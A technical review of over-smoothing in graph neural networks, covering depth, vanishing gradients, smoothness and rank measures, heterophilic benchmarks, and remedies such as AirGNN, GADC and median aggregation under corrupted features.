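The explanation also overlaps with over-smoothing. Irrelevant nodes do harm only if the network mixes them into the average, and Wu, Chen and colleagues had defined over-smoothing as the point where the effect of such mixing outweighs the reduction in noise. The two explanations differ in practice because a residual connection can preserve a node's own signal but cannot make distant nodes informative.

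Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Message Passing Neural Networks with Diffusion Distance-guided Stress Majorization*, examined GCN representations through 20 layers on CiteSeer, WikiCS and Chameleon, a heterophilic network of Wikipedia pages. They measured the distance between the representations of connected nodes from different classes. Over the first six layers, accuracy tracked this distance more closely than it tracked a measure of smoothness over all nodes. The main problem in shallow networks may therefore be that nodes mix with neighbours of other classes.

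Some tasks also require information from distant nodes. For example, a label could record whether a node is more than five steps from a particular node. A graph with such labels can be highly homophilic, yet a two-layer network could not solve the task from uninformative features. In *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2026) report that a new design becomes more accurate with depth, including on graphs with long-range dependencies. The flat curves for GCNII therefore describe these benchmarks better than graph networks in general.

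### Vanishing gradients

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, blame the weights and the ReLUs, not the smoothing, for the failure of deep networks.

The problem begins with the random initial weights. A ReLU sets about half its inputs to zero, which halves their average square. Glorot initialisation, a standard way of choosing the initial weights, keeps the average square roughly constant through the weight matrix but does not compensate for the ReLU. After 32 layers, less than a billionth of the original squared size remains, even without smoothing. The gradients for the early layers' weights shrink in much the same way. He initialisation doubles the variance of the weights to offset this loss, but Park and colleagues found that several graph-learning libraries and many studies of over-smoothing use Glorot.

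Park and colleagues tested each part of the layer in 128-layer networks on Cora and Chameleon. Three common measures of smoothness fell about as fast without the smoothing step as in the full network, but much more slowly with smoothing alone. The researchers conclude that smoothing contributes little to the decline.

That conclusion is too strong, because all three measures also fall when the features merely shrink. Roth and Liebig had shown that the relative differences between nodes collapse in linear networks whatever the size of the weights, and this experiment does not test for that collapse.

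Experiments that fix the training problem give more persuasive evidence. Park and colleagues added residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward to its output, and batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's average over the nodes and divides by its standard deviation. They trained GCNs on eight graphs, with up to 1,024 layers on six of them. With both additions, accuracy stayed stable as depth grew. Accuracy was still highest with few layers on many graphs, but more layers worked best on ogbn-arxiv, Chameleon and Squirrel (another Wikipedia network).

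But these additions also counteract smoothing. On a graph where every node has the same degree, subtracting the average removes exactly the zero-frequency pattern that repeated smoothing leaves behind. Kormann and colleagues note that Scholkemper and colleagues proved that a GCN with both additions does not over-smooth. The experiment therefore shows that very deep GCNs can be trained, but not which of the two problems had prevented this before.

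Park and colleagues also gave every node the same features and trained the networks on the usual labels. On each of five graphs, the GCN was at least 91.3 per cent as accurate as it was with the real features, and on Chameleon it was more accurate. GATs and networks without links could not learn from identical features.

The GCN succeeded because its smoothing weights depend on degree, so one round of smoothing already gives a hub and its neighbours different values. Further layers can pick up more of the graph's structure, which is especially informative on Chameleon. In *Adapting to Heterophilic Graph Data with Structure-Guided Neighbor Discovery*, Tenorio, Navarro and colleagues (2025) raised Chameleon's edge homophily from 0.23 to 0.65 by linking nodes with similar structural roles. Linking nodes with similar features gave only 0.21.

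Park and colleagues see the result as proof that a GCN can recover from over-smoothing. But over-smoothing in a GCN leads to features proportional to √(d_i+1), not identical ones. A GCN without bias terms that starts from such features gives every node the same class, however many layers it has.

### Class separability

In *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica argue that researchers should measure whether the classes remain separable, not how close together the nodes' features are. For example, doubling every weight matrix in a bias-free ReLU network raises the Dirichlet energy without changing any prediction. On Cora, they found that a GCN's energy divided by the squared norm of its features barely changed with depth, with or without the doubling.

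Nodes can also move closer together while the classes become easier to tell apart, as happens in the early rounds of smoothing in the two-class models. High energy does not guarantee accuracy. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica point to an experiment by Rusch and colleagues in which GCNs lost accuracy with depth both with and without bias terms, although energy collapsed only in the GCNs without bias terms.

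These examples show that low energy does not necessarily mean low accuracy, but they do not explain why the classes stop being separable in a particular deep GCN. The cause could be smoothing, or it could be vanishing gradients or overfitting, both of which Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica list as possibilities.

### Rank as a measure of over-smoothing

Zhang, Deidda and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, agree that energy is a poor guide, but argue that over-smoothing is still a cause of lost accuracy and that critics have relied on the wrong measure. In trained networks, accuracy can drop long before the energy does, because the representations lose variety without becoming identical.

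To capture this, they used the effective rank, which roughly counts the independent patterns in the representations. For example, it equals 3 when three patterns have equal strength and the rest have none. They trained GCNs and GATs at eight depths from 2 to 24 layers on seven graphs. They calculated the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of each measure, after subtracting 1 from the ranks. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion.

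| Measure | Average over graphs and networks | GCN on Cora | GCN on Amazon-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet energy | −0.72 | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| Dirichlet energy divided by squared norm | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Mean average distance | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Effective rank | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The negative values for Dirichlet energy mean that less accurate networks tended to have more energy, the opposite of what the usual account predicts. Effective rank tracks accuracy far better. This result is a serious reply to Kormann and colleagues, whose comparison used distances and energies but not ranks.

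A high correlation across depths is easy to obtain, though, because any measure that falls steadily with depth will tend to correlate with accuracy when accuracy also falls. In Kormann and colleagues' results for the GCN on CiteSeer, the number of layers alone has a correlation of −0.99 with accuracy. *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026) similarly criticizes some existing measures for largely tracking depth. A stronger test would compare networks of the same depth and check whether those with higher rank are more accurate.

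A fall in rank also doesn't show that smoothing caused it. Zhang and colleagues show that both the averaging matrix and ReLU-like functions can contribute to the fall. If training fails, a deep network's nearly random layers can lower the rank even without links between nodes. The correlations therefore support the view that deep GCNs lose useful variety, but are compatible with Park and colleagues' explanation for the loss.

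### Flaws in heterophilic benchmarks

Many earlier claims about depth and heterophily relied on the Chameleon and Squirrel graphs. In 2023, Platonov and colleagues found that both contain many duplicate nodes. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can score well by matching the copies. Gains on the original versions of these graphs are therefore unreliable evidence that deep or specialised networks handle heterophily better.

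Platonov and colleagues proposed five replacements, which differ greatly in edge homophily. It is 0.05 on Roman-empire, 0.38 on Amazon-ratings, 0.68 on Minesweeper and 0.84 on Questions, according to *Task-Relevant Null-Space Residuals for Non-Injective Neural Mappings* (2026). The high values come mostly from unequal class sizes. If four fifths of the nodes belong to one of two classes, random edges join nodes of the same class 68 per cent of the time. *Torch Geometric Pool* (2025) reports a measure that corrects for class size, which is only 0.01 for Minesweeper and 0.08 for Questions.

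In Roman-empire, each node is a word, and edges join words that are next to each other or grammatically related, as *Swarm-Inspired Generation of Collective Behaviors in Graph Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains. The task is to predict each word's grammatical role. In Amazon-ratings, edges join products that customers often buy together, and the task is to predict a product's average rating.

### Smoothing costs and what other changes recover

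*What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) gives scores for the same features before and after smoothing, which separates the cost of smoothing from the difficulty of training a deep GCN. The scores are in per cent:

| Input to the classifier | Roman-empire | Amazon-ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 64.5 | 39.1 |
| Features smoothed once | 45.0 | 41.0 |
| Features smoothed twice | 44.8 | 42.9 |
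| All three side by side | 76.0 | 41.8 |

On Roman-empire, the first round of smoothing lowers the score by 19.5 points and the second by only 0.2. Nearly all the loss therefore occurs at depth 1, before over-smoothing can have developed. A word's own features are a strong clue to its grammatical role, but a word has about three neighbours on average, so smoothing typically leaves those features with only about a quarter of the weight.

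The neighbours' features also help when they are used alongside the word's own features instead of replacing them. Concatenating the raw and smoothed features raises the score to 76.0, 11.5 points above the raw features alone. On Amazon-ratings, smoothing helps slightly even though most edges join different classes, so a low h alone does not predict that smoothing will hurt.

GCNII's best result on Roman-empire, 65.1 per cent at four layers, is close to the 64.5 per cent for the raw features. The set-ups differ, but much of GCNII's large gain over the GCN could come from keeping each word's own features rather than from using distant words. GraphSAGE, which also keeps a node's own representation separate, scored 64.6 per cent with only two layers in Kormann and colleagues' tests.

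Scores for networks called GCN can differ by more than the effect of depth. On Roman-empire, Kormann and colleagues' two-layer GCN scored 41.5 per cent, while *Beyond Oversquashing* (2026) lists 73.7 per cent for a GCN and 85.7 for GraphSAGE, both taken from earlier papers. The networks in Platonov and colleagues' benchmark included residual connections and normalisation. In *Classic GNNs Are Strong Baselines* (2024), Luo, Shi and Wu raised the GCN's score to about 91 per cent with careful tuning, and found that residual connections help most on heterophilic graphs. A residual connection lets a network keep a node's features instead of replacing them with an average, so these scores do not show that plain smoothing is harmless.

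On the homophilic graphs, the same additions mostly recover accuracy lost by adding layers. GCNII beats the GCN by 44.4 points on Cora at 64 layers but is 0.8 points behind the two-layer GCN. Its best results are 2.1 points above the two-layer GCN on CiteSeer and 0.9 points above it on PubMed. Anyone who only wants good accuracy on clean versions of these graphs can avoid most of this loss by using two layers.

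The choice of features could change some of these comparisons. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) rebuilt Roman-empire and Amazon-ratings with features from several text encoders, including a deliberately weak one, to study how node representations affect networks. Keeping a word's own features separate helps a network less when those features contain little information.

### Clean accuracy and corrupted features

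A deep GCN that has already failed can't lose much more accuracy, so corrupting the node features after training would probably leave the 16-layer GCN on Cora at 31.9 per cent. For the same reason, a deep network that keeps most of its shallow accuracy on a hard task may not have resisted over-smoothing. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 24-layer GCN kept 86 per cent of its two-layer accuracy on Amazon-ratings and 27 per cent on Cora, but accuracy on Amazon-ratings is low at any depth.

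Stable clean accuracy is not evidence of robustness either, because accuracy does not measure the class margins. On the six-node cycle with the labels +, +, +, −, −, −, clean accuracy would stay constant from zero to five rounds, even though the network becomes three times easier to mislead between the second round and the fifth.

Networks such as GCNII would be a better test of whether depth increases vulnerability. Their clean accuracy on Cora is the same at 2 and 64 layers, so a difference under corruption would be easier to attribute to depth. The result would still apply only to networks with residual connections, which protect abnormal nodes less well.

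The best networks on Roman-empire depend heavily on each word's own features, so replacing those features with noise should do more damage there than on Cora, where neighbouring papers often share a class. An ordinary GCN might lose fewer points than those networks because it relies less on the word's own features and starts from a much lower score.

Park and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of depth under corruption by giving every node the same features. On Cora and PubMed, accuracy tended to rise as they added layers, up to 1,024. With no feature signal left to smooth away, the extra layers helped the network learn from the graph. But identical features introduce no false differences between nodes, and the network trained on them from the start, so the result does not apply to noise or deliberate changes that appear after training.

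## Trials of altered smoothing

Most changes to smoothing aim to keep deep networks accurate on clean features. To help with corrupted features too, a change must both keep nodes distinguishable and limit the harm from errors, at corrupted and clean nodes alike. On a heterophilic graph, it must do this without treating real differences between neighbours as errors.

### Fixed residual connections

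After many rounds, a residual connection with weight a multiplies a pattern of frequency λ by

a / (a + (1−a)λ)

With a = 0.1, the filter keeps 18 per cent of the strength of a pattern at frequency 0.5 and 7 per cent at frequency 1.5. No pattern disappears, so nodes stay distinguishable at any depth. But the filter also keeps part of any error, which is consistent with APPNP's low accuracy on abnormal nodes when it has residual connections.

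Heterophilic graphs benefit only partly. On the six-node cycle with alternating classes and a = 0.5, the class signal settles at 3/7 of its original strength, and a corrupted node is misclassified when its error exceeds about 0.65. This threshold is far higher than the 1/19 after four rounds of plain smoothing, but lower than the threshold of 1 for a classifier that ignores the links.

### Adaptive initial residuals

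A single residual weight may not suit every node. Shirzadi, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Adaptive Initial Residual Connections for GNNs with Theoretical Guarantees*, give each node its own balance between its neighbours and its original features:

H(k+1) = σ(Λ Q H(k) W(k) + (I−Λ) H(0) Θ(k))

Q is the smoothing matrix without self-loops, and W(k) and Θ(k) are learned. The diagonal matrix Λ weights node i's neighbours by Λ_i and its original features by 1−Λ_i. In one version, the network computes Λ_i from those features. The other version assigns a high Λ_i to the 5 to 10 per cent of nodes with the highest PageRank, a measure of centrality, and a low Λ_i to the rest.

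The main theorem says that the Dirichlet energy stays above a positive minimum at any depth. Without learned weights or a nonlinear function, this minimum is

(1−Λ_max)² / (1 − Λ_min² q) × E(H(0))

where q is the smallest non-zero squared eigenvalue of Q. The idea is that every layer adds back some of the original differences.

The proof requires a function such as the leaky ReLU, because an ordinary ReLU can erase differences between negative values. It also assumes that the smoothed and original features tend to vary in the same direction across edges, which Shirzadi and colleagues connect to homophily. Two linked nodes with features 1 and −1 violate this assumption. If Λ_i is 1/2 for both, the first layer turns both features into 0. Later layers restore part of the difference, and the features settle at 1/3 and −1/3.

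The printed minimum is also wrong when nodes have different weights, because multiplying two unequal features by different numbers can make them equal. Suppose two linked nodes have features 2 and 1 and neighbour weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The first layer gives both nodes 4/3, so the energy is zero. The features eventually settle at 10/7 and 8/7, with an energy of 0.08, which is below the theorem's minimum of 0.125. The weaker conclusion still holds in the linear version, where the energy cannot go to zero as depth grows unless it started at zero.

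Corrupted input persists for the same reason. In the linear version, the original features and their errors both pass through the matrix (I−ΛQ)^(-1)(I−Λ), so node i keeps at least a share 1−Λ_i of its own error. The best PageRank settings for Cora set Λ_i to 0.3 for nine tenths of the nodes. Those nodes would keep at least 70 per cent of their own errors, although their neighbours would receive less.

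In the learned version, corruption also changes Λ_i. If pure noise with mean zero replaced a node's features, Λ_i would be as likely to fall below one half as above it, so about half of such nodes would rely more on their false features than on their neighbours. Shirzadi and colleagues did not test corrupted features, so the size of this effect in trained networks is unknown.

They did test heterophilic graphs with clean features. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

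| Graph | GCN | GCNII | GraphSAGE | Adaptive residuals, PageRank version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.2 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Texas | 55.9 | 59.5 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Wisconsin | 47.1 | 60.4 | 76.7 | 79.0 |
| Chameleon | 33.4 | 36.2 | 50.2 | 65.0 |
| Squirrel | 27.2 | 28.8 | 36.7 | 49.0 |
| Actor | 27.3 | 35.2 | 34.1 | 33.8 |

GraphSAGE achieves most of the same gain on Texas and Wisconsin, probably because it also keeps a node's own features separate. The largest advantages over GraphSAGE are on Chameleon and Squirrel. These graphs match the original versions in size, and the original versions contain many duplicate nodes.

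### The objective and updates of AirGNN

Liu, Ding and colleagues designed AirGNN to vary the residual weight according to how unusual a node looks. Like APPNP, it first passes the raw features through a small network, whose output is X(0). It then looks for features X that minimise

λ Σ_i ‖x_i − x_i(0)‖ + (1−λ) tr(X^T (I−P) X)

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1, not a frequency. The first term penalises each node for moving away from its starting features, and the second is the Dirichlet energy.

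APPNP effectively penalizes the square of that distance, so the pull back towards the starting features grows with the distance and is strongest at badly corrupted nodes. Without the square, the pull is equally strong at any distance, and smoothing can overcome it.

Each round has three steps:

1. Smooth the current features: Y = PX(k).
2. Compute each node's weight: β_i = max(1 − γλ/‖y_i − x_i(0)‖, 0).
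3. Combine the two: x_i(k+1) = (1−β_i) x_i(0) + β_i y_i.

The step size γ is 1/(2(1−λ)), which makes a gradient step on the energy term equal to one round of smoothing. The other two steps handle the distance penalty exactly. They move the node from its starting features towards the smoothed ones and stop at a distance of γλ from the smoothed ones. If the starting and smoothed features are less than γλ apart, the node keeps its starting features. The residual weight is 1−β_i.

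For example, take six nodes that all link to one another. Five have a starting feature of 1, and the sixth has a corrupted value of 7. With λ = 0.5, γ is 1 and γλ is 0.5. The first step gives every node the average, 2. The corrupted node's deviation is 5, so its β is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9, and its new value is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5. A clean node's deviation is 1, so its β is 0.5 and its new value is 1.5.

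Further rounds improve this result. From the third round on, the clean nodes are back at exactly 1, while the corrupted node approaches 1.6. A fixed residual weight of 0.1 would leave the clean nodes at 1.9 and the corrupted node at 2.5.

In this group, AirGNN eventually limits the remaining error to 0.6, however large the original error was, but reducing a large error takes many rounds. If the corrupted value were 601, the clean nodes would still be at 97.5 after the ten rounds that Liu, Ding and colleagues used, compared with 91 for the fixed residual connection. The small network that runs before these updates may enlarge or shrink an error.

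### Results under random and deliberate errors

On clean data, AirGNN was about as accurate as APPNP, at 83.9 against 84.2 per cent on Cora. *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* gives these accuracies, in per cent, when random numbers replace the features of some of Cora's test nodes:

| Share of noisy nodes | AirGNN, noisy nodes | AirGNN, normal nodes | AirGNN, all nodes | APPNP with residual, all nodes | APPNP without, all nodes |
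|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.4 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| 10% | 43.3 | 74.1 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 36.2 | 62.5 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| 30% | 33.7 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 42.5 | 45.5 |

AirGNN does roughly as well on noisy nodes as APPNP without residual connections, and at least about as well on normal nodes as APPNP with them. It therefore avoids most of the trade-off between performance on noisy nodes and performance on normal ones.

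AirGNN prevents much less of the harm to normal nodes than to noisy ones. With a tenth of the test nodes noisy, its accuracy on normal nodes is 9.8 points below its clean accuracy, compared with 13.0 points for APPNP with residual connections. At the two highest noise levels, the two networks perform almost equally on normal nodes.

In both the noise test with a tenth of the nodes noisy and the feature attack on 40 nodes, the average residual weights in the last round show that the mechanism works as intended.

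| Graph | Noisy nodes | Normal nodes, noise test | Attacked nodes | Normal nodes, attack test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.013 | 0.078 |
| CiteSeer | 0.012 | 0.193 | 0.070 | 0.311 |
| PubMed | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.041 | 0.174 |

On Cora, normal nodes kept 38 times as much residual weight as noisy ones, but only six times as much as attacked ones. Attacked nodes are harder to detect because most of their features remain intact.

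AirGNN was still more accurate on attacked nodes than the other five models, and its lead grew as the attacker changed more features. But the attack method, Nettack, chooses its changes using a simplified GCN rather than AirGNN. An attacker who knew AirGNN's rule could keep each deviation below γλ. In the group of six nodes, an error of up to 0.6 survives in full.

The choice of λ also matters. On five further graphs, accuracy fell quickly at high noise levels, which Liu, Ding and colleagues attribute to tuning λ on clean data. Retuning it on corrupted validation data greatly improved the results on Coauthor CS. This approach would require labelled examples with the same kind of corruption as the test data.

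### Clean nodes that look corrupted

Liu, Ding and colleagues did not test AirGNN on heterophilic graphs, where there is clear reason to expect problems. AirGNN measures only how far a node's starting features are from the smoothed ones, and this distance can be large both for a corrupted node and for a clean node whose neighbours belong to another class.

In the cycle with alternating classes, with features of 1 and −1 and γλ = 0.5, a clean + node has a smoothed value of −1/3. Its deviation is 4/3, so its residual weight in the first round is 0.375. If corruption changes its feature to −1, the node matches both neighbours exactly, so its deviation is zero and its residual weight is 1. AirGNN therefore gives the corrupted feature more weight than the clean one.

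AirGNN can still keep part of a heterophilic signal. On the clean cycle, the features settle at 0.375 and −0.375, whereas a fixed residual weight of 0.1 would leave only 0.077 and −0.077. Raising γλ above 4/3 would preserve the clean features completely, but it would also preserve every error with a deviation below the new threshold. A better rule would compare a node's features with those typical of its class next to such neighbours, which requires information about the classes.

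### Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution

AirGNN targets errors at a few nodes. When every node is noisy, a node with few neighbours may not have enough independent values to average. *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case with a method called GADC.

They start from the usual aim of staying close to the observed features while keeping Dirichlet energy low. They then imagine an adversary who changes the Laplacian, within a distance ε, to make the energy as large as possible. The worst change has an exact formula, and it adds a penalty on the overall size of the features. An approximate solution replaces P with

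T = P − ε XX^T / ‖XX^T‖

and combines the features from depths 0 to K:

a Σ_k (1−a)^k T^k X

The entries of XX^T measure how similar each pair of nodes is, and ‖XX^T‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the extra term helps against noise by connecting nodes that have no edge between them.

They added Gaussian noise to every feature before training. The accuracies below are in per cent, averaged over 100 runs:

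| Graph | Noise scale | Network without links | GCN | APPNP | AirGNN | GADC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.1 | 41.0 | 53.5 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| Cora | 0.5 | 14.9 | 28.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Cora | 100 | 15.0 | 28.4 | 61.8 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| CiteSeer | 0.5 | 17.4 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 36.9 | 47.8 |
| PubMed | 0.05 | 36.5 | 36.9 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

GADC has a clear advantage under strong noise on CiteSeer and PubMed, but little of it seems to come from the adversarial term. Removing that term lowered accuracy from 67.6 to 66.5 per cent on Cora at scale 0.5, and by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three larger graphs at scale 1.

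A rough calculation suggests why. If all 2,708 papers had feature vectors of the same length, the term would lower each paper's weight on itself by at most 0.02 when ε is 1, the value used for Cora. In a separate test with randomly flipped word features, the chosen ε was only 0.00001 at two of the three noise levels on Cora. GADC still beat APPNP at those two levels, by 2.0 and 5.4 points.

The amount of smoothing is a more likely explanation. On the citation networks, GADC combined features from up to 16 rounds with a residual weight of only 0.03. The other networks kept the settings from their original papers, which their designers had chosen for clean data. If the amount of smoothing does explain the result, more smoothing made the network more robust to this kind of noise, the opposite of what the claim about over-smoothing predicts.

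Denoising doesn't really explain the result at scale 100, because even averaging over all of Cora's papers would leave noise with a standard deviation of about 1.9 in each feature, larger than the 1 that marks a word as present. But smoothing gives nearby papers similar random numbers, and a network trained on these numbers can learn which regions of the graph belong to which class. This wouldn't work if the noise appeared only after training.

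Liu, Chen and colleagues did not test errors confined to a few nodes, so GADC's effect on clean neighbours is unknown. They also did not measure whether GADC keeps nodes distinguishable at greater depths.

A different variant, for heterophilic graphs, subtracts a multiple of the similarity between neighbours from each edge's weight. With ε = 1, accuracy rose from 74.9 to 77.8 per cent on Texas and from 73.2 to 78.2 per cent on Wisconsin, but hardly changed on Actor. With ε = 4, accuracy fell to 60.8, 53.1 and 25.2 per cent on the three graphs, respectively. These tests used clean features. Corrupted features would also distort the similarities that determine the edge weights.

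### Filters that can keep sharp differences

Negative weights let a network subtract neighbours' features instead of adding them. APPNP combines smoothed features from different depths with fixed positive weights. Navuluru and colleagues contrast it with GPR-GNN, which learns these weights and lets them be negative. If GPR-GNN learned a weight of 1 for the original features and −1 for one round of smoothing, it would compute X − PX. This multiplies each pattern by its frequency λ, so it strengthens sharp differences relative to slow variation.

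Whether altering the smoothing helps depends on which graph frequencies carry the class signal. The table shows how much three filters change the signal-to-noise ratio of a slow signal and an alternating signal on the six-node cycle when every node has independent noise. The slow signal is 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, and the alternating signal is 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1.

| Filter | Ratio multiplied by, slow signal | Ratio multiplied by, alternating signal |
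|---|---|---|
| PX, ordinary smoothing | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| X − PX | 0.17 | 2.67 |
| All frequencies except 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Independent noise is equally strong in every pattern, so a filter that keeps a pattern for its signal also keeps the noise in it. The filter in the last row preserves both signals and two thirds of the noise. Keeping only the alternating pattern would multiply the ratio for that signal by 6. A single corrupted node's error also spreads evenly over the patterns on this graph, so the filter in the last row keeps two thirds of the error's squared length.

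A network trained on clean data may not learn the narrow filter. When frequencies with little class signal contain no noise, removing them does little to reduce the training loss. If the features are corrupted later, the network lets through the noise at those frequencies.

FAGCN, the network from *Beyond Low-frequency Information in Graph Convolutional Networks*, adjusts smoothing separately for each edge. It computes a weight between −1 and 1 from the features of the edge's two nodes, multiplies the neighbour's features by this weight, scales them by degree and adds a share of the node's own original features.

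Suppose this share is 0.3 on the alternating cycle and both edge weights are −1. A + node then gets 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3, so its neighbours strengthen its signal. If corruption changes the node's feature to −1 but the edge weights stay the same, the result is 0.7, which still has the right sign. But the node now looks like its neighbours, so the network may change the weights to 1, which makes the result −1.3. An error can therefore do more damage when features also determine the edge weights.

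Zhao, Zhang and He (2026), in *Generalized Linear Graph Representation*, learn one rule for the whole graph with two adjustable numbers, α and l:

αD + (1−α−l)A

The network adds neighbours' features when α + l is below 1 and subtracts them when it is above 1. The corresponding energy is the sum of squared differences across edges, weighted by α + l − 1, plus the sum of squared feature sizes, weighted by 1 − l. Training can therefore move between smoothing and sharpening. Zhao and colleagues report that the method improved several networks on both homophilic and heterophilic graphs.

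Their stability theorem covers changes to edges, not to features. It limits the shift in any eigenvalue to (α√N + |1−α−l|) times the size of the change, where N is the number of nodes. For a graph the size of Cora with α and l both equal to 1, that factor is about 53, so the guarantee is weak even for edges.

### Medians instead of averages

Another approach keeps the neighbourhood but replaces the average with a median. In the group with five values of 1 and one of 7, the average is 2 and the median is 1. The median would still be 1 if the corrupted value were 601. AirGNN's unsquared distance penalty works on a related principle, since the median minimises the sum of unsquared distances.

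The median's protection against corrupted features depends on a clear majority of the values agreeing. Suppose a node and eight of its nine neighbours have feature 1, and the other neighbour has −1. The median stays at 1 even if three of the nine correct values become arbitrarily negative, whereas lowering a single value by more than 8 makes the average negative. If the ten values are evenly split between 1 and −1, the median is 0, and one error can move it to −1.

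Small neighbourhoods are also a problem. On the six-node cycle with classes +, +, +, −, −, −, repeated medians never change the clean features, so there is no over-smoothing. But if the middle + node has an error of −c, with c above 1, both neighbouring + nodes have the wrong sign after one round, because each already borders a − node. After two rounds, all three + nodes have the wrong sign. Two rounds of averaging would keep all the signs correct for errors of up to 1.5.

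Medians have other drawbacks:

- With independent Gaussian noise, the median of ten values has a variance about 1.4 times that of the average.
- If a word appears in two papers out of six, the average records 1/3 but the median records 0. Applied directly to Cora's word features, a median would erase most of the information.
- On a strongly heterophilic graph, the median ignores a node's own class and returns its neighbours' value. A classifier can learn the reversed rule, but not if the neighbourhoods are evenly mixed.

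A soft median avoids some of these problems. It is a weighted average in which each value's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the median. If the weight is e^(−distance), the soft median of the group of six is 1.003.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested one such network, Soft-Median-GDC, against an attacker who knows the defence and changes edges. On Cora it scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 59.7 for a GCN and 72.0 for a GADC variant that weights edges by feature similarity. When the attack also affected training, the scores were 56.8, 49.0 and 70.7. Like a corrupted feature, a false edge adds an unusual value to the neighbourhood. But the features were intact, and each score comes from a single run, so this is only indirect evidence about corrupted features.

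### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Keeps nodes distinguishable? | Limits harm from corrupted features? | Works on heterophilic graphs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed residual connections | Yes | No for abnormal nodes, little effect on normal ones | Partly, with clean features |
| Adaptive initial residuals | Yes, under the theorem's assumptions | Not tested | Yes, with clean features |
| AirGNN | Not measured directly | Yes for abnormal nodes, partly for normal ones | Not tested |
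| GADC | Not measured directly | Yes for noise on every node, not tested for a few abnormal nodes | Small gains from another variant, with clean features |
| Filters with negative weights | They can | Depends on the frequencies they keep | Yes, with clean features |
| Soft median | Not measured directly | Tested only with changed edges | Not tested |

No experiment on these remedies combines corrupted features with a heterophilic graph. The results for AirGNN and the adaptive initial residuals suggest that this combination would be difficult to handle, because AirGNN gains robustness by relying less on the features of unusual nodes, while the adaptive residuals gain accuracy by preserving what makes those nodes unusual.

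### Wrong labels in graph classification

Low Dirichlet energy can also accompany robustness. In *Robustness of Graph Classification*, Wani, Bucarelli and colleagues (2024) studied networks that assign one label to a whole graph and were trained with some wrong labels. In one experiment, they gave wrong labels to 20 per cent of the graphs in a six-class sample of PPA, a collection of protein networks.

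The energy of the node representations fell early in training. It then stayed low with correct labels, but with wrong labels it rose again as the network began to fit the mislabelled graphs. Wani and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the energy to detect overfitting. Networks fitted wrong labels more readily when the graphs had few nodes or the training set was small.

In one trial, researchers tried to prevent the rise in Dirichlet energy by removing negative eigenvalues from a weight matrix in each layer, since these can push neighbouring nodes apart. This made the representations smoother and the network more robust, but it slowed training and made it less stable. The result is stronger evidence of a causal link between energy and robustness than a correlation alone, although changing the weights can affect more than the energy.

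These findings are consistent with the harm that over-smoothing can do in node classification, because a network can classify a whole graph without distinguishing its nodes. For example, if all nodes have the same degree, and every node has the value 1 in one graph and 2 in another, both graphs have zero energy but are easy to tell apart.

The corruption also differs, because wrong labels do harm during training, while wrong features can do harm after it, when the weights are fixed. Smoother representations make it harder for the network to learn the sharp distinctions it needs to fit wrong labels. Removing negative eigenvalues could even make classification worse on a heterophilic graph, because a network with residual connections can use those eigenvalues to amplify the sharp differences that identify the classes.
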